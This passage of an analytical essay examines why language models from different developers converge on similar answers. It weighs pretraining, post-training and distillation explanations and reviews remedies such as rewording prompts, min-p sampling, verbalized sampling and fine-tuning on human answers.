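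Two models can have the same loss while making different predictions, so uniform performance doesn't mean identical answers. The pool also included prompts from every task, so part of the effect is ordinary learning about new questions. Because all three models began as the same base model, the experiment doesn't show how models with different pretraining would affect one another.

A simple calculation shows what mutual training could do to metaphors. Suppose two developers' own texts use the river with frequencies *q*_A and *q*_B. In each round, a share *s* of each developer's training data comes equally from the two models' latest outputs, and the rest is the original text. If each model learns its data perfectly, the gap between them becomes

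*p*_A − *p*_B = (1 − *s*)(*q*_A − *q*_B).

With *s* at one half, models that start at 60% and 20% move to 50% and 30% in the first round and then stay there. If the only other metaphor is the thief, the chance that their answers match rises from 44% to 50%, while the average chance that a model repeats itself falls from 60% to 54%. Mutual training can therefore make models more alike while making each one less repetitive, so it can't by itself explain why chat models so often repeat themselves.

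### Looking for traces of borrowing

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also looked for signs of distillation in released models. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, at 3.63, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o.

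According to Lee and colleagues, Microsoft explicitly designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT outputs, which makes it a useful comparison. It scored 4.05, slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Those two models' high scores are consistent with distillation, but similar training goals could also produce them. On the mathematics prompts, Phi-4 and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model even scored higher than the earlier GPT-4o, perhaps because good solutions to the same problem tend to look alike.

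Lee and colleagues also used adversarial prompts to see whether models would claim to be another company's model. The table gives the share of attempts in which the models did.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

They conclude that base models show more distillation than aligned ones. A simpler explanation is that base models have not been taught their own names, so they use names that are common in their training text. Those names could come from people's articles about ChatGPT as well as from ChatGPT's own answers. The two tests also give conflicting results for Llama 3.1 70B, whose chat version resembled GPT-4o the least but whose base model misidentified itself the most. Phi-4 learned from GPT outputs, yet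 it usually said that Microsoft had built it, alone or with OpenAI. The names a model gives are therefore a poor guide to how much it learned from other models' outputs, although these results suggest that text by or about other chatbots reached Alibaba's and Meta's pretraining data.

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested ten models' opinions with multiple-choice questions on 20 topics, including immigration and surrogacy. Qwen 2.5's answers were close to those of the GPT models, but DeepSeek's were not, despite claims that DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT. Kour and colleagues caution that the Qwen result could come from overlapping data, similar architectures or shared fine-tuning goals.

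They also counted refusals as neutral answers, which may have contributed. On women's rights, where −1 means the strongest support, GPT-4 Turbo averaged −0.87 when it answered, closer to DeepSeek-V3's −0.76 than to Qwen's −0.47. But it answered only 56% of the time. With refusals counted as zero, the averages become about −0.49 for GPT-4 Turbo, −0.71 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.44 for Qwen. On this topic, at least, Qwen resembles GPT-4 Turbo more in how often it avoids a strong position than in the positions it takes.

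DeepSeek-V3 thus resembles GPT-4o in its general answers but not in its opinions. That could happen if DeepSeek had learned from GPT answers about practical tasks, or if it had not and both companies wanted similar answers to those tasks.

### Why the dates matter

The web contained very little chatbot text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any convergence among models whose training data ends earlier must have another cause. Ceron and colleagues found closely matching political stances in three pretraining datasets, one of which, Pythia's, predates ChatGPT. At least some of what developers' data has in common is therefore older than ChatGPT.

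Pythia and Meta's OPT could provide a similar test for metaphors. If both used the river metaphor most often after an assistant's greeting, chatbot text couldn't be the reason. If their most frequent metaphors differed but newer base models shared one, it would be more plausible that the newer models learned it from chatbot text, though the older models' lower capability might also explain the difference.

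Borrowing should also make models more alike over time, as chatbot text accumulates. Patel and colleagues did find increasing similarity since 2023, but the same would happen if developers had adopted similar filters or post-training methods. Comparing models from different periods would be more informative, because text can pass only from earlier models to later ones. Two models that learned their answers from the same earlier model should resemble it about as much as they resemble each other. Patel and colleagues have so far compared only models from the same period, but they could use the answers they already have to check whether newer models are unusually close to the older GPT models whose answers are common in public datasets.

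### When post-training becomes pretraining

Suppose raters at one company prefer river metaphors, so its chatbot learns to use them, and users post its answers online. A second company then trains its base model on those pages, and the model learns to favor river metaphors before any post-training. Researchers studying the second company's checkpoints would correctly conclude that the preference came from pretraining. Yet the second model might not have had that preference if the first company had used different raters.

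This can compound over several generations. Suppose people use a river in 60% of metaphors for time and a thief in the rest, and every company's post-training sharpens its model's preferences with γ = 3, as in the earlier examples. The first chat models would use the river 77% of the time. If half of each later generation's pretraining text came from the previous chat models, the river's share would eventually rise from 60% to 79% in base models and from 77% to 98% in chat models. If only a tenth of the text came from chat models, the shares would level off at 62% and 82%.

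In that example, people's writing supplies the initial preference, post-training strengthens it, and pretraining passes the stronger version on. The agreement depends on all three, so it can't be attributed to a single stage.

Researchers could still measure how much AI-written text in the training data adds to the similarity. They could train two sets of small models in the same way, one on web pages collected before November 2022 and one on recent pages, then compare their answers with those of older chat models. If the second set resembled the chat models more, that would be evidence that it had picked up the similarity from their outputs. Human writing has also changed since 2022, so they would need a third set trained on recent pages after a classifier had removed as much AI-written text as possible.

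## What each explanation predicts for remedies, and how remedies have fared

Each explanation of why developers' models agree suggests a different way to make them agree less.

| | Should make models' answers less alike | Should do little | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining explanation | Different pretraining text | New instruction or preference data | Companies that pretrain their own models |
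| Post-training explanation | Different example answers, raters or rewards, or mixing in the base model | Different web text followed by the same post-training | Anyone who can fine-tune a base model |
| Mixed claim | Weaker sharpening, or base models with different favorites | New post-training data that sharpens just as strongly | Developers, at either stage |

The table omits prompts and sampling settings because changing them is a poor test of the cause. An aligned model that answers "river" nine times out of ten can still produce other metaphors, and a new prompt may elicit them whichever training stage caused the preference. New prompts are still easy for anyone to try.

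### More variety or more difference

A remedy can make each model's answers more varied without making the models differ from one another. Suppose that, when asked for a metaphor about time, 40% of people choose a river, 30% a thief, 20% a weaver and 10% a fire, and that two developers train their models to reproduce those proportions exactly. The models' answers are then indistinguishable, and any two answers match 30% of the time, whether they come from the same model or from different ones.

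Whether this reduces agreement between the models depends on how similar their outputs were before. If both had used the river 90% of the time and the thief 10%, their agreement would fall from 82% to 30%. If one had used the river 90% of the time and the other the thief 90%, their agreement would rise from 18% to 30%. In both cases, each model would repeat itself much less.

A model's own answers can also become more alike while different models' answers grow further apart. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 and compared answers by how common their words were. On this measure, the distance between each model's own answers fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between different models' answers rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

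One possible target is the level of similarity between human answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 65.7 out of 100, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models scored higher. Even the least similar pair of model families scored 71.7. If every developer matched its model to the human answers, the score between models would fall to about 65.7, but the models would all draw on the same ideas in the same proportions.

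### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, chosen in advance, of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]". The simplest added the word "creative". The others told the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. They collected 50 answers from each of 15 models for every combination of rewording and topic, using 12 topics.

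One of their measures, the participation ratio, estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in. If λᵢ is the variance in direction *i*, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and it equals the number of directions if the variation is spread evenly over them. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the average ratio for a single model from 9.3 to 19.2 and the ratio for all the models' pooled answers from 13.8 to 44.8.

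It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. When Claude Fable 5 labeled a sample by main idea, the most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to 34% with the poet prompt. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant. The share of answers that fitted no common idea roughly doubled from 20%. Some of these answers may have contained new ideas that were too rare to count, since an idea was counted only if it appeared in at least ten of 100 answers.

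The rewordings also had different effects within and between models. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the poet prompt raised the average embedding distance among all the pooled answers from 0.341 to 0.443, while the directions of the models' average embeddings moved slightly closer together. These figures allow a rough estimate of how variation within models and variation between models each changed.

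| Average embedding distance | Plain prompt | Poet prompt (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Between answers from one model | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Between answers from two models | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Part due to differences between the models' average answers | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The poet prompt lowered between-model similarity, but only because each model repeated itself less. Some of the model pairs share a developer, because the 15 models come from three companies. Two other measures gave more favorable results. The models' averages varied in 2% to 28% more directions, depending on the rewording and the measure.

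The instruction to avoid what most language models would say raised the pooled distance by 9.7%, the least of the five, even though it directly targeted agreement between models. Models that all avoid the same first choice, such as the river, may move to the same second choice.

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give true diversity if their training overlaps. The estimates above suggest that combining models helps somewhat, since answers to the plain prompt differ more between two models than within one. But a single model given the poet prompt produced answers about as varied as all 15 models' pooled answers to the plain prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so it is unknown whether the metaphors from the poet prompt were any good.

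### The dispute over min-p sampling

Another option is to change how the software picks each token, without changing the prompt. Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a top probability of 0.8, the cutoff is 0.08. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues report in *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) that this method improves both the quality and the diversity of text.

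Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0. It reduced extreme repetition, but 81% of answer pairs from one model still had a similarity above 0.7. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that the problem needed solutions in training. In the current version, they describe training as one part of a broader approach and argue that users shouldn't have to find the right settings themselves.

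Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about other methods, and no evidence about whether training would do better. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. The original analysis had left out a third of the scores, and the full set showed no advantage over ordinary sampling. Min-p's developers then ran a second human study, which they read as support for the method, but the critics found no advantage there either. Schaeffer is an author of both critiques, though the ratings come from min-p's own developers.

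The objection to the original conclusion is sound, but other evidence suggests that changing the sampling method isn't enough. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) found that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore diversity in book reviews and code, and suspected that alignment was the cause.

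A sampling rule can only work with the probabilities the model produces, while a new prompt changes those probabilities. If a model assigns 90% to the river and 5% to the thief at the deciding word, a min-p fraction of 0.1 removes the thief, unless a high temperature has already evened out the probabilities.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the prompting remedy from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for five possible responses with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a repetitive model gives the most typical response to any request. Asked for a joke about coffee, it tells the same one every time, but a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones.

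On poems, stories and jokes, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. A plain request for a list scored 2.93 for jokes and 2.07 for poems, so the probabilities added little for jokes but more for poems.

The most informative test used checkpoints of Tulu 3 70B. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO). With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's. Post-training therefore made the model much more repetitive without removing its ability to write varied poems, as the mixed claim predicts.

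This result also weakens the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their main evidence was that switching off a model's reasoning did not restore variety, but better prompts still might.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether verbalized sampling made different developers' models less alike, and one of their results suggests a limit to how much it could. When asked directly to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset (KL divergence 0.12). If every developer's model came that close to the same frequencies, the models would all name a wider range of states, but in similar proportions.

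Lists can also reveal differences between models. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) asks models for numbered lists, sorts the entries into concepts and compares how prominent each concept is. It finds common defaults, but also rare answers that recur and patterns specific to particular models. It suggests that differences between models may be hardest to see in single answers. Strong sharpening could hide these differences if models share a first choice but rank the alternatives differently.

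There is a hint of this in Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors about time. Although the prompt asked for one metaphor, 132 of the 750 answers offered several. The river came first in 34% of these, and it was the metaphor in 85% of the answers that gave only one. The comparison is uncertain because the two groups of answers come from different mixes of models. Three Gemini models offered several metaphors more than 80% of the time, while the OpenAI models never did.

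In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) show that models' outputs can score higher on diversity and still lack variety. They had six models write school mathematics problems, then tried verbalized sampling and a second prompt for 20 responses with diverse teaching values. By embedding similarity, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems became about as varied as those in a human-written curriculum (0.342 compared with 0.347). But across the models, the share of problems that required only computation fell only from 81% to 64%, while the human share was 49%. Problems in which students had to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare.

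Those shares also allow a rough estimate of similarity between models. If every model had the average share, two problems from different models would both be computation exercises 66% of the time with a direct request and 41% of the time with the new prompts. The figure for two human-written problems is 24%.

Verbalized sampling has drawbacks too. It lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and very long lists made the answers worse. Someone who wants only one metaphor also needs software that picks from the list at random, since always taking the most probable entry could produce the river metaphor again.

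Developers have their own reason to use verbalized sampling, which is that it can improve synthetic training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems and fine-tuned other models on them. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without fine-tuning, 30.6% after fine-tuning on problems from direct requests, and 37.5% after fine-tuning on problems from the best version of verbalized sampling. More varied synthetic data might also make one model's habits less likely to pass to another, though this experiment didn't test that.

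### Training on people's answers

A more lasting remedy is to fine-tune a model on many different people's answers to each prompt. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests ordinary SFT for this purpose. Given *n* human answers yᵢ to prompts xᵢ, training minimizes

−(1/n) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where q is the model's distribution. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its data, so this objective has no built-in preference for the most popular answer.

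To measure success, the paper divides the chance that two of the model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match:

R = Σ q(y)² / Σ p(y)².

Here p is the human distribution. R is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, and above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people do. The paper also proves that the two chances can't differ by more than the square root of KL(p ‖ q). So a model that predicts human answers almost as well as possible must give answers about as varied as people's.

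In the experiments, researchers fine-tuned two Gemma and two Qwen chat models on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1 on every survey. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

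These ratios compare each model with people, not with other models, but the proof extends easily to two models. If models A and B have KL divergences K_A and K_B from the same human distribution, then

|M(A, B) − Σ p(y)²| ≤ √((K_A + K_B)/2),

where M(A, B) is again the chance that their answers match. If both divergences are 0.01 and two people match 30% of the time, the models must match between 20% and 40% of the time. Google's and Alibaba's models would then be no more repetitive than people, but they would also have lost most of whatever made them different from each other. To keep them different, the two companies would have to learn from different groups of people.

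Tan and colleagues had much less success with human data. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on human-written problems from 10 units of a mathematics curriculum and on teachers' comments on essays, then tested them on other units and assignments. SFT lowered embedding similarity by 20.6%, and DPO, with human answers preferred and model answers rejected, lowered it by 16.0%. Yet 96% of the generated mathematics problems still asked students to compute or construct something. These models had to apply a teacher's range to new material after seeing fairly few examples, whereas a survey question has only a few possible answers.

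Quality also fell. After DPO, only 76% of the problems the Llama model wrote were solvable. After SFT, only 75% of the two models' essay comments met the standards for accuracy and relevance, and many relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

Drawing SFT data from more varied sources may help restore variety, even when other models wrote the answers. Olmo 3 recovered some variety in its second round of SFT, which drew on more sources. But Fortier and colleagues doubt that diversifying SFT data can undo favorites learned in pretraining.

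### Changing the reward or keeping the base model

Preference training normally pushes a model towards typical answers, but developers can choose preference pairs that push it towards rarer ones. Tan and colleagues describe one such method, diverse preference optimization (DivPO), which pairs a rare preferred answer with a common rejected one. Its developers reported more varied personas and creative writing. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on sampling diversity, lists reinforcement learning methods that reward rare outcomes, add a bonus for answers that differ in meaning, or replace the usual KL penalty with one that favors covering more answers.

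Whether such methods make different companies' models differ depends on how the companies define "rare". If each company compares an answer only with its own model's other answers, two models that both overuse the river will both learn to use it less, and may then both switch to the thief. To make its model stand out, a company would have to count an answer as common when rival models give it too.

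Mixing in answers from the base model is a better test of the explanations. *Sampling More, Getting Less* lists collaboration between base and aligned models among the existing approaches. The simplest version would take half of the answers from each. In the earlier example of four metaphors, two models with the same favorite matched 89% of the time after strong sharpening, while their base models matched 28% of the time. With an even mixture, they would match 48% of the time. For the two models with different favorites, mixing would raise agreement from 8% to 23%.

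This remedy reduces agreement between companies' models only if the base models agree less than the aligned models do, as the post-training explanation predicts. If the pretraining explanation is right, the base models should agree at least as much, and the remedy shouldn't help. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models both strongly favored the thief after an assistant's greeting, so mixing would probably do little to reduce agreement on that prompt.

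Developers could also skip SFT and DPO. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 were trained this way and kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they were much less reliable. They solved 49% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished reasoning model. Given 16 attempts at each problem, they solved 94% to 97%. All of these models share one base model, so these results can't show whether different companies' models would agree less without SFT.

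### Different pretraining text

If shared web text causes the similarity, reducing it requires at least one developer to train on something else. The trials of looser filtering described earlier used benchmark scores to compare models, and these don't show whether answers to open-ended requests became more varied.

In theory, pretraining on different text would have nearly the opposite effect to a better prompt. It could give two base models different favorites, so that their aligned versions would rarely match even after strong sharpening. Someone who consulted both companies' models would then get two different metaphors, but each model would still repeat itself as often as before, so someone who always used the same one would notice no improvement.

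Post-training could also cancel some of the benefit of unusual pretraining text. For example, talkie apparently picked up the list-heavy style common on the web from the modern model that judged its answers. A developer that paid for such text might therefore need unusual raters as well.

### Where agreement is useful

Many requests don't benefit from varied answers. Two models should give the same answer to an arithmetic problem, and Wu and colleagues note that narrower output sometimes helps, as when models more often produce efficient code. *Reach Into The CHOIR* adds that agreement can be informative if models reached the same concept independently, which is hard to show for models that may have learned from one another.

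When a question has many right answers, a model can give more varied answers without making more mistakes. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling produced a wider range of correct answers, and nearly all the answers were still correct. Karouzos and colleagues note that current training methods can't preserve diversity only where it is beneficial. A chatbot's developer could instead use a prompt that asks for variety only when it helps, such as when a user wants a metaphor rather than a sum.
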